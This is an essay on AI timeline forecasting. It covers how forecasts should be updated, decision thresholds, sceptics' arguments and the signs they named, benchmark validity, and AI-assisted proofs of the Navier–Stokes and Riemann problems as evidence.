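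The rule doesn't require a forecast to rise as often as it falls. If transformative AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2041 and the yearly hazard is constant, there is a 95.5 percent chance that the first year passes without it, which lowers the forecast to about 48 percent, and a 4.5 percent chance that it arrives, which raises the forecast to 100 percent. The average of the two forecasts, weighted by their chances, is still 50 percent. So a long run of moves in one direction doesn't prove that a forecaster reacts too slowly.

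### What is the 50 percent line for?

Fifty percent is the right threshold for a bet at even odds, or for saying that something is more likely than not, but it has no special importance for most other decisions. In his newsletter, Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, quotes a risk-assessment researcher who recommends deciding on the thresholds first, because such probabilities matter only in relation to particular decisions.

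In the simplest case, preparing for transformative AI is worthwhile on average if the probability that it arrives is higher than the cost of preparing divided by the benefit if it does. A plan that costs $1 billion and would save $20 billion if transformative AI arrived is worthwhile if the probability is above 5 percent. If the plan cost $15 billion, the threshold would be 75 percent, and even a forecaster who put the probability at 50 percent should reject it.

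Open Philanthropy reasoned along these lines when it made AI risk a priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he then argued that the stakes, far higher than in any US policy issue Open Philanthropy had taken on, more than made up for a chance of only 10 percent. His other reasons were that few people were working on the risks and that useful work was possible. If the chance of transformative AI within twenty years had been negligible, he would still have kept AI as a focus area, but with a lower priority.

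He chose twenty years because philanthropy often takes a long time to produce results, especially when it helps a new research field grow. Lead time is a strong reason not to wait until the probability reaches 50 percent before acting. If a sponsor starts a ten-year programme only when the chance of transformative AI within five years reaches 50 percent, the programme will probably finish too late. Under the constant-hazard forecast of 50 percent by 2041, a ten-year programme that starts now has a 37 percent chance of finishing too late.

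Projects with long lead times can still be worthwhile, though. In *Broad timelines* (2026), Toby Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving before then. The book therefore keeps 80 percent of its expected value, and writing it may still be the best thing its author could do. One commenter replies that most people should still concentrate on early arrival, partly because fewer people are preparing for it and partly because a world that has changed less is easier to plan for.

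Karnofsky anticipated the complaint that anyone can get to 10 percent by saying that nobody can prove the probability is lower. He agreed that this would be a bad argument, but said he would have gone lower if his technical advisers had found more numerous and more varied unsolved problems, or if surveys had put a 10 percent chance much further in the future. He also gave 5 percent or less to other claims that might have looked about as likely without investigation, such as meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within twenty years. These are good signs that his number reflected evidence. But much of that evidence came from private conversations with a few researchers, three of them close friends, and he didn't expect his account to convince outsiders.

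In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on evidence that outsiders can't examine. They think a government that restricts what people do, for instance by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes them a justification they can check. A forecaster can justify a probability with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a record of accurate forecasts, but they argue that nobody can do so for human extinction by AI. Pooling forecasts may not help, because the forecasters may all be biased in the same direction. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

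They criticise forecasts of extinction, not forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. They think forecasts of clearly defined AI milestones can be useful, and they don't object to private organisations using forecasts, even of extinction, so a grantmaker spending its own money could accept most of their argument. Some of their criticisms also apply to timelines, though. The historical comparisons are loose, no accepted theory tells us how much computing power AGI needs, and nobody has a track record on fifteen-year AI forecasts.

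But doing nothing also depends on a probability. If a government accepts the estimate of what the $1 billion plan would save but rejects the plan, it is acting as if the chance were below 5 percent. One reader of the essay asks why a good policy should have to work if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. Ord compares such a government to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because the experts also think it may not erupt. The sensible compromise is to ask for more justification when a measure costs more or restricts people more. Even a rough estimate of a 10 percent chance can justify training specialists or paying for better measurements, while a ban lasting years needs evidence that the people it affects can examine for themselves.

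### One number or a range?

A single probability curve over arrival dates gives a range of years. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks people should communicate the whole range, because most listeners treat a single year as a deadline. In a forecast by Kokotajlo that Ord discusses, AI as good as top experts at almost all cognitive work has a 28 percent chance of arriving during the current US presidential term and a 35 percent chance of arriving during the next. A plan for only the next term would neglect the other 65 percent of the probability.

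A range of *probabilities* for a fixed year means the forecaster can't choose between several curves. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability, and it is often enough for a decision. Preparations that cost $1 billion and would save $8 billion if transformative AI arrived by 2041 are worthwhile when the probability of that arrival is above 12.5 percent. Someone whose range is 20 to 60 percent can go ahead without settling on one number.

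The difficulty comes when the range includes the threshold. Suppose a minister gives three-quarters of the weight to advisers at 5 percent and one quarter to advisers at 30 percent. The average is about 11 percent, so preparing isn't quite worthwhile. But if she wanted to minimise her worst regret, she would prepare. Preparing wastes $0.6 billion on average if the advisers at 5 percent are right, while failing to prepare costs $1.4 billion if those at 30 percent are right.

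Some people like the second rule because it guards against the more harmful mistake. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 interview, lists choosing a plan to minimise regret among the common errors. In this simple form, the rule is suspect because it ignores how credible each view is. Adding an adviser who says 90 percent, and whom nobody believes, would make the case for preparing look much stronger. Versions of the rule that give less weight to less credible views avoid the worst of this problem, but they require the minister to choose weights again.

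A forecaster should give both a central number and a range. The number is needed to score the forecast later and makes it easier to combine with others, while the range shows readers how much the forecast depends on choices that another careful person would have made differently. Karnofsky did something similar in 2016 when he said he was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 10 percent or more, and highly confident of 1 percent or more. The forecaster with the indicator could write: "About 30 percent by the end of 2041, if nobody deliberately slows development. Reasonable choices of method and weight give anything from 10 to 60 percent. I will move to 55 percent if the indicator appears by the end of next year, and to 13 percent if it doesn't."

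## What do sceptics doubt, and what would change their minds?

Sceptics have different reasons for thinking that transformative AI is more than fifteen years away. Some expect AI to become extremely capable but think that firms, hospitals and governments will need decades to reorganise around it. Others think today's methods lack an ingredient that more computing power won't supply. Still others share an older doubt about any forecast in which the future breaks sharply with the past. No single kind of evidence can resolve all these doubts. A record result in programming should matter a great deal to someone who thought language models would never program well, but hardly at all to someone who expects hospitals to take decades to reorganise around AI.

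### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known proponents of the first view. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, divides the path from laboratory to economy into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, people and firms decide whether to use them, and use gradually spreads through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in the laboratory needn't bring the economic effects much closer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades.

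Their argument is strongest where the limit lies outside the AI. A better model might design a drug in an afternoon, but trials in patients would still take years to show whether it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that AI can't remove such limits by improving its own design.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said "We're not AI skeptics" and compared AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution. So he expects transformative AI by Karnofsky's definition, and his disagreement with the optimists is about the date. The original essay gives no probabilities and describes what its authors consider the median outcome. If "decades" means a median of thirty years, the essay is consistent with a 29 percent chance of transformative AI within fifteen years,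 assuming a constant hazard, and with about a 7 percent chance, assuming a hazard that doubles every five years.

The evidence that would count against Narayanan and Kapoor depends on which of their claims it tests. Their core thesis is that AI affects society through a long chain of causes and that people can intervene at many points along it. They call this a very weak claim, which many readers find almost tautological, and it could be true even if the whole chain took five years. The claim that the chain will take decades is much riskier, and could be wrong even if the core thesis is right. Only the riskier claim bears on a forecast for 2041.

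They are at least consistent about what doesn't count as evidence. When GPT-5's disappointing reception in August 2025 won them new supporters, they told those supporters that they might have misunderstood the thesis. They were right to do so, because anyone who wouldn't treat an impressive model as evidence against slow adoption can't treat a disappointing one as evidence for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that capabilities are easier to predict than what people will do with them, and a forecast by one of their opponents supports this better. In 2021 Kokotajlo forecast the years up to 2026, and Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". His predictions about society were mostly wrong even in direction, as he has acknowledged. This is thin evidence, since it is one forecast by one person.

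They have made two concessions. First, they agree with the *AI 2027* camp that their own forecast would be refuted if people built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, though that evidence would come too late to be much use as a warning. The second concerns an earlier event, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. In September 2025 they said their reasoning held even if AI began to improve itself. By July 2026 Narayanan said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and he named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause of one.

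This looks like a real but small change. Narayanan still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and he titled a third of the talk "Why I'm not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement". In October, The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) introduced him as someone who thinks past technologies offer a road map for dealing with AI. His concession is also vague, because "discontinuity" could mean anything from research going twice as fast to a new industrial revolution in a year. Until someone attaches a number to the word, the two sides can look at the same acceleration and disagree about whether a discontinuity has happened.

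Optimists reply that strong AGI would do much of the adopting itself. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to get the full benefit of electricity, but a firm that already employs remote workers could take on an AI in much the same way. AI companies could also use it in their own research without waiting for anyone else. This reply is good for work that people do on computers, but much weaker for clinical trials, building permits and anything else that requires someone to wait for a result or take legal responsibility for it. The balance between these kinds of work matters less if strong AGI comes early, because from 2030 society would have eleven years to adopt it before the end of 2041.

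### A missing ingredient

Gary Marcus thinks the problem is the technology itself. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he complains that language models lack world models (internal representations of how things in the world behave) and make things up even when users tell them not to. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long made a similar complaint about systems trained mainly on text. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems, says that companies pay large numbers of people to write training examples that patch particular failures, and that this makes the models look more general than they are.

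Marcus's remedy is to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. According to Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he thinks the big companies have quietly started doing this, for instance in Claude Code, while publicly saying that scaling is enough.

If Marcus is right, pure language models may never reach AGI. But the leading systems are no longer pure language models, and his objection is little help in predicting when they will reach it. A forecast for 2041 covers whatever companies have built by then, regardless of what it is called. Marcus has accepted at least one test of that kind, a bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that AI won't be able to do eight out of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, a year from now.

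Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, specifically doubts that models will soon learn on the job as new employees do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he describes an industry that builds practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argues that this work is pointless if models will soon learn such skills for themselves, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. He called himself moderately pessimistic about AI progress in the short term and explosively optimistic in the long term.

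His argument suggests watching whether companies stop paying to train models skill by skill. The argument is slightly weaker than it looks, though, because a company might sensibly teach Excel skills that will be obsolete in three years if customers pay for them in the meantime. It might also hope that models with pre-taught programming skills will help its researchers find the better method of learning.

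Tsvi Benson-Tilsen raises the most fundamental doubt. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Abram Demski, he argues that a powerful mind depends on many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an enormous search, and that people have found only a few. He sees little sign that current systems contain the rest. He says they do poorly on truly new problems, need far more data than people do, and do much less with what they know than a person could. He also thinks children mostly work out the concept of a chair for themselves and then attach the word to it, and that language models don't acquire concepts that way.

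Demski concedes much of this but doubts that the weaknesses are permanent. A system that only imitates text is limited to what people can write. In 2022 OpenAI began training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, which raised the limit to what people can *recognise* as good. Models trained on problems with checkable answers followed in 2024, and human judgement no longer limits them on such problems. He sees no reason why companies shouldn't find further changes of this size. He also points to a research competition in which small language models learned from roughly as much text as a child encounters and reached the level of GPT-2. This supports his case, but GPT-2 dates from 2019, and he compares its writing to that of a middle-school pupil.

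An onlooker in the debate said Demski was playing whack-a-mole, because he could suggest a fix for every weakness Tsvi named, but there would always be another that nobody had yet put into words. Demski answered that capability researchers can fail as often as they like and try again. He added that AI doesn't have to overcome every weakness, as long as it becomes good enough at research to speed up the search for what is missing.

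Demski also admits that his median date for superintelligence depends on whom he last talked to. It is decades away after he talks to Tsvi, but less than ten years away after he talks to Kokotajlo. This breaks the rule that updates must balance, but it shows how little the evidence available at the time narrowed a thoughtful person's estimate.

One of Demski's tests was to ask a model to prove a new theorem. He reported that it typically gave a plausible proof that assumed what it was meant to prove, and that newer models only made the mistake harder to find. But in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to a famous open problem, so nobody can still say that the missing ingredient is the ability to prove new theorems.

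Whether this also answers Tsvi depends on how the AI did it. Demski distinguishes between the enormous amount that follows from existing human knowledge and ideas that go beyond it. A proof could follow from existing knowledge and still be new to every mathematician alive. Some sceptics said in 2025, before any such success, that they expected AI to settle conjectures without inventing new concepts. They can fairly repeat that argument now, but a sceptic who named famous open problems as the test can't fairly turn to it.

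Other tests still support the sceptics. The weaknesses that Hong and METR found in messy work are much closer to Patel's concern than any mathematics problem is.

Even if sceptics are right about the limits of current methods, they can't conclude that transformative AI is far away. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) still says that transformers, the design behind today's language models, won't lead to transformative AI. But it gives a range of two to ten years, leaning towards the shorter end, because it predicts that transformers will speed up the discovery of something better.

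An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Two forecasters are both 70 percent sure that current methods are insufficient, and both think transformative AI has an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2041 if they are sufficient. The first thinks that if current methods are insufficient, a replacement has a 30 percent chance of arriving and transforming the world in time, which makes the overall probability 0.3 × 80 plus 0.7 × 30, or 45 percent. The second gives the replacement only a 5 percent chance, which makes the total about 28 percent. Their forecasts differ because they disagree about how long researchers will need to fix the faults of language models, even though they agree on what those faults are.

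Language models are one recent precedent for a quick answer. The first GPT model appeared in 2018 and, Demski thinks, wrote at about elementary-school level. Seven years later, AI reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad. But many other promising approaches to AI made little progress in seven years, and people in 2018 couldn't easily have told whether GPT would be one of them.

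### Distrust of breaks with history

Income per person in the United States has grown by around 2 percent a year for well over a century. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived during that time. Some people expected each of them to change everything, and they did change a lot, but the growth rate hardly moved. A sceptic who knows nothing about how AI works can still reasonably ask why it should be the exception.

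In August 2026 the economist Ben Moll bet money on this kind of continuity, in a wager about US growth with the philosopher William MacAskill and three others. *Growth bet* (2026) uses the official figures for real GDP per person and measures growth from the previous all-time peak. If output per person falls by 6 percent and then rises by 8 percent, for example, only the 1.5 percent above the old peak counts, so neither side can win through an ordinary recovery from a recession. The population includes only humans, even if statisticians someday decide to count AI systems.

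These terms are unusually careful, and they specify evidence against the historical doubt that would be hard to explain away. But that evidence would come late, because transformative AI would be well under way by the time growth visibly accelerated in the national accounts. Someone who waited for it could learn that the optimists were right, but too late to do much about it.

Optimists respond to the historical argument by pointing to breaks in the trend over a longer history. Income per person barely grew for thousands of years before the industrial revolution, so a forecaster who extended that trend from 1750 would have missed the sustained growth that followed. Such breaks are rare enough to justify starting with a low probability, but forecasters should still consider the evidence about AI.

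An earlier bet shows that such signs can be hard to interpret. In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought that many people's timelines were too short. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* reproduces their offer, an even bet that no more than one event on a list would happen before 2026. The list included a score above 80 percent on every subject in the MMLU exam benchmark, and a training run for a single model on hardware costing a billion dollars. Barnett and Besiroglu lost. When people reviewed the list about three years later, the events involving benchmarks and mathematics had happened, but two involving performance in the physical world had not. This fits the sceptical view that AI succeeds on tests long before it succeeds elsewhere.

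### A sceptic who named his sign

A researcher who comments on LessWrong is a rare example of a sceptic who named a sign to watch for, saw it appear, and then said how he interpreted it.

In spring 2025 the commenter discussed *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. The longest tasks AI could then do on METR's tests took a person about an hour. Kokotajlo asked whether that time would at least quadruple within a year. The commenter expected it to level off, and was more confident that it wouldn't grow sixteenfold in two years. He said he would become very worried that AGI was near if the trend continued. Kokotajlo agreed that he would lengthen his own timelines significantly if the trend faltered.

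The commenter later said that competent independent work by AI would make him at least 75 percent confident in the short-timelines view. Another forecaster asked what would count, and suggested messy software tasks that take a skilled person a week and require checking back with whoever set them. The commenter set a lower bar, saying that time horizons of 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would be enough.

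He based the number on his suspicion that much of the apparent progress was an illusion caused by models fitted to benchmarks. He expected progress to stall on tasks of between 4 and 16 hours, because longer tasks require an AI to build up its own understanding of the problem. The sign was a good one because long horizons were improbable under his theory but likely under Kokotajlo's, so the result was bound to favour one of them.

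In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra notes in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement alone didn't prove that the horizon had passed eight hours. But the model also solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

The commenter conceded a bet with Kokotajlo on task lengths. He now thought very short timelines were more likely than not, though he still gave some probability to much later dates, and he was moving towards research that would produce results sooner. He could have disputed the result, because his condition was about *realistic* tasks, and METR's Thomas Kwa points out in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that none of METR's tasks at the time involved interaction with a person.

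This is an imperfect example of changing one's mind on schedule. "More likely than not" is less than 75 percent, although he may have meant an earlier date the second time. For someone who began at 20 percent, reaching 75 percent takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 12, while reaching 55 percent takes a ratio of only about 5. He also said that the measurement was not his main reason. Months earlier, he had written that he had underestimated reasoning models and that, if he had to bet, he would bet on continued progress. He therefore partly expected the sign before it appeared, so it gave him less reason to change his estimate.

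By contrast, one commenter on *METR's 14h 50% horizon impacts the economy more than ASI* called the same measurement "obviously noise" from a set of tasks that had become too easy. That was a fair worry about a single figure with such a wide interval. Noise should have produced some lower readings afterwards, but by November METR was reporting models that could finish tasks about a working week long. The tasks had changed in the meantime, so the comparison isn't exact, but a fortyfold increase in under two years is well beyond the sixteenfold increase that the first commenter had thought unlikely.

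Another sceptic had rejected this sign before it appeared. He told Kokotajlo in 2025 that he could easily imagine models passing METR's eight-hour tests, but not a model that could reliably do a software engineer's day of work. He suspected that models solve long tasks by recalling patterns from solutions they have seen, and that nobody knows at what length this stops working. He had no reason to change his view much in February 2026, because he had expected the result. The evidence that should change his mind is about work inside companies, where Naam found much shorter horizons.

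### What would make optimists expect a longer wait?

Optimists should also say what would change their minds, and some have already revised their forecasts. Early in 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028, partly because of two new models, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5. That August, Greenblatt lengthened his timelines after GPT-5. He had thought it quite plausible that 2025 would bring unusually fast progress, and it hadn't. He concluded that if AI took over all AI research before 2028, the cause would probably be a breakthrough that broke the trend.

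Many others did the same. In an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin (2026) describes how the first reasoning models shortened people's timelines in early 2025, and how later that year timelines grew longer than they had been before those models existed.

Optimists do update in both directions, so the stronger criticism is that they update too easily on the latest release. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, a moderate change for several months of surprising results. Kokotajlo's shifts are more striking. In spring 2025 he gave even odds of superhuman coding AI by mid-2028. By the end of the year his median for a similar milestone had slipped to late 2029, and by August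 2026 it had come forward to November 2027. Some reversals are normal when evidence is noisy, but anyone who plans around such a forecast should expect it to move by a year or more in either direction before long.

For optimists, evidence for a later date has to be something that fails to happen. Kokotajlo's test was whether coding horizons would fall behind METR's trend. They grew about twelvefold in the year after February 2025, well above his threshold of fourfold. A slowdown is still worth watching for because, according to Kwa, one parameter in the AI Futures Model, which describes how much growth in horizons speeds up, can move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050. If doubling times stopped shrinking for two years, anyone whose forecast relies on that acceleration should make it much later.

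Greenblatt also predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50 percent horizon of years or even decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't need many new ideas. He expected a horizon of hours or days at higher reliability. METR's estimate of a working week doesn't settle this, because it comes from a wider range of tasks. If the 50 percent horizon on his kind of task turns out to be a few weeks, he should lower his probability, just as he raised it in the spring.

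Greenblatt is himself sceptical of forecasts faster than his own. Anthropic had said it expected "powerful AI", roughly a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he restated this as a testable prediction and gave it about a 6 percent chance. If no such system exists by then, that will count heavily against anyone who was confident there would be one, but very little against him.

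### Where the signs stand

Sceptics have explicitly promised to reconsider if they see some of the signs in this table. The other signs come from bets or predictions whose failure should also make them reconsider.

| Who | Position | Sign | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Adoption takes decades | People build and deploy strong AGI within a decade | Not met, with about nine years left |
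| Narayanan | The normal-technology framework holds for now | A discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement | In July he thought it had not happened |
| Marcus | Pure language models won't reach AGI | AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027 | Open |
| Patel | AGI requires learning on the job | Models learn new skills by themselves, so companies stop teaching them one by one | Not shown |
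| Tsvi | Current AI lacks many necessary ideas | Strong performance on truly new problems | Partly met in mathematics |
| Moll | Growth will stay near its historical path | US GDP per person grows faster than the bet's threshold | Not met |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, in 2022 | Timelines are longer than many people think | At least two listed events before 2026 | Met, and they lost the bet |
| LessWrong commenter | Progress will stall on longer tasks | Horizons of 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks | Met on METR's tasks, and he changed his mind |
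| Kokotajlo | AI will automate coding within a few years | Coding horizons fall behind METR's trend | Not met, and he now expects it sooner |
| Greenblatt | Very fast progress in 2025 was plausible | No unusually fast progress by August 2025 | Met, so he lengthened his timelines, then shortened them in 2026 |

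## Which AI achievements should count as evidence?

Most of the signs that sceptics and optimists have named are things an AI might do, such as finishing a longer task or solving a truly new problem. Such an achievement can change a forecast only if the two sides gave it different probabilities beforehand, an AI couldn't reach it by a shortcut, and it resembles the ability they disagree about.

If an AI can pass a test without the skill it is meant to measure, a pass is weaker evidence than people expect. Suppose an optimist gives AI a 60 percent chance of having the skill by 2028, and a sceptic gives it 10 percent. If an AI passes exactly when it has the skill, a pass favours the optimist by six to one. But if an AI without the skill still has a 40 percent chance of passing, perhaps because the answers have leaked onto the internet, the optimist should expect a pass with 76 percent probability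 and the sceptic with 46 percent. A pass then favours the optimist by only about 1.7 to one.

### What a benchmark score measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that AI benchmarks have too little of it, and that scores can overstate or understate what a model can do. Companies can train directly on any task precise enough for a computer to mark, as they can with METR's tasks. A model will also score higher on multiple-choice medical questions if it always guesses when unsure, though guessing is dangerous in a clinic. Scores can be too low because an agent that could do a job may fail the test when a website asks it to prove it is human.

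A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. If optimists and sceptics both expected saturation, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, however hard the questions are, but the date can still be evidence. Todd forecast a score of 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, but AI had almost reached it by September 2026. If an optimist had given such a score by then a 30 percent chance and a sceptic 10 percent, its early arrival would favour the optimist by three to one.

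Todd had also suspected that solving hard problems with known answers was a long way from having new ideas, a doubt about FrontierMath's construct validity. But AI solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics at about the same time as it mastered FrontierMath, so in that field the two abilities turned out to be close. Benchmarks of office work may be worse guides, if Naam's figures from inside companies are right.

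### Mathematics as a test case

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Hardly anyone expected AI to solve one soon. The December 2024 survey's median date for this was about 2054, so Todd was bold to give it a 7 percent chance of happening by December 2027. In mid-2026 the median on Metaculus' *when will ai solve a millennium problem* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had forecast and the question required the AI to work independently.

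In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down. The solution shows that they can. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all six unsolved Millennium problems, with up to 10,000 copies working at once, and had the proof after about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher.

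On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Even after the Navier–Stokes problem was solved, superforecasters had given only a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

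These results astonished both optimists and sceptics, so their surprise doesn't favour either side. If Todd's 7 percent represents the optimists' forecast and a sceptic would have said 3.5 percent, the ratio is only 2. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel varied more. The most hopeful quarter gave AI at least a 50 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem or substantially helping to by 2030, while the least hopeful quarter gave it 10 percent or less. That is a ratio of 5 or more, but someone can be hopeful about mathematics and doubtful about transformative AI, so the ratio between optimists and sceptics is probably lower.

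#### The case for a large update

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, thinks the Riemann proof is much stronger evidence than earlier AI results, for reasons quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). People had singled out the Riemann hypothesis long before any AI could attempt it, whereas sceptics could say of earlier results that AI had solved whichever famous problems happened to suit it. That objection is fair for Navier–Stokes, since OpenAI tried six problems. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of being solved, the chance of solving at least one was 26 percent.

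Yudkowsky also expects the methods to generalise to any task whose results people can definitely test, including improving AI. If he is right, what is happening in mathematics will later happen in every other field with a reliable test.

The proof may also be evidence of whether AI can invent new concepts. In March the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created" to solve it, or at least a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge says he combined two very different ideas in a simplified setting, and that Claude then outpaced him with suggestions that left him in awe. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to need years to work out what is in the proof. If number theorists then use a concept from it on other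 problems, sceptics who expected AI to settle conjectures without inventing anything should change their minds.

It is less clear that anyone named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a *warning sign* and said what it would indicate. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagines an AI that converts the solar system into computing hardware to solve the problem. His example illustrates how a harmless-looking goal can have terrible consequences, and it implies nothing about how close transformative AI is once a proof exists. The LessWrong commenter who said what task length would change his mind gave a much more useful warning sign.

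#### The case for a small one

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but doubts that it will carry over to much else. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus thinks current AI couldn't have done it alone. Alpöge and Claude also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of mathematics that has no equivalent in medicine or business. Hundreds of people, if not thousands, wrote its more than two million lines over several years.

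The checker matters most because it lets an AI try thousands of arguments, throw away every one that Lean rejects and learn from the rest, with almost no harm from each mistake. Nobody can check a business plan or a new treatment that way. Aaronson reports that mathematicians have had to retract several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate, but none that had one. He gives this as a reason to trust the Riemann proof, but it also supports Marcus's position, because it implies that AI's work is less reliable without a checker even in mathematics.

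AI had less human help with Navier–Stokes, but that result isn't a perfect test of independent ability either. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI says its researchers and agents didn't see the pair's work before its release, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

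Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof should give people insight, and that these proofs don't. Whether this matters to a forecaster depends on how the result will be used. A patient can benefit from a drug that nobody understands, but researchers often need to understand the last result well enough to choose the next question.

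Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world chess champion, which changed little outside chess. The comparison is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and does many other jobs. Marcus's record on predicting AI progress is mixed. He dismissed a 2025 forecast of this kind of progress as "pure fantasy", as Todd points out, but his 2024 prediction that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields has held up well.

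#### How far should a forecast move?

The onlooker in the earlier example had reached a 32 percent probability that AI will improve quickly and transform the world within fifteen years, 48 percent that it will improve quickly on tests without transforming the world that soon, and 20 percent that progress on both will be slow. How she should change these numbers in response to AI's achievement in mathematics depends on how probable she thinks that achievement was under each view, given everything that had come before.

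| Chance of the results if AI transforms the world | If AI improves only on tests | If progress is slow | Her new probability of transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2% | 39% |
| 20% | 16% | 2% | 44% |
| 20% | 10% | 2% | 55% |

The top row is roughly Marcus's position. Mathematics is so easy to check that AI is just as likely to succeed in it even if it stays poor at everything else. Under that assumption, success in mathematics nearly eliminates the slow view but has little other effect. The bottom row is closer to Yudkowsky's position, because there success in mathematics is twice as likely if the same methods are about to work elsewhere.

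The middle row seems roughly right for now. A general-purpose model contributed to the Riemann proof, so the result is some evidence of general ability. But the leading models still did poorly on Hong's tests of real work at about the same time. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks AI has overtaken people in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". Even if he is right, how hard a task is for people may be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI.

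A mathematical result can justify a large update about AI in mathematics but only a modest one about AI in other fields. Within a week of the proof, the probability on prediction markets that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5 percent to over 50. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5 percent was too low.

### Long, messy tasks

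To decide between the two views on which AI improves quickly, a forecaster needs achievements that a computer can't easily mark. Kapoor and colleagues call such tests open-world evaluations. An AI agent attempts one or a few tasks that would take a person days or weeks, usually on live websites with real customers or officials. People may step in when something irrelevant blocks the agent, such as a CAPTCHA. The evaluators then read the record of what the agent did instead of relying on an average score.

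They chose long, messy tasks because companies find these harder to train for directly, and because real work involves incomplete instructions and unexpected situations. Using only a few tasks also lets evaluators spend far more on each attempt, which helps them find the best an AI can do today. That level of performance may soon become cheap and common.

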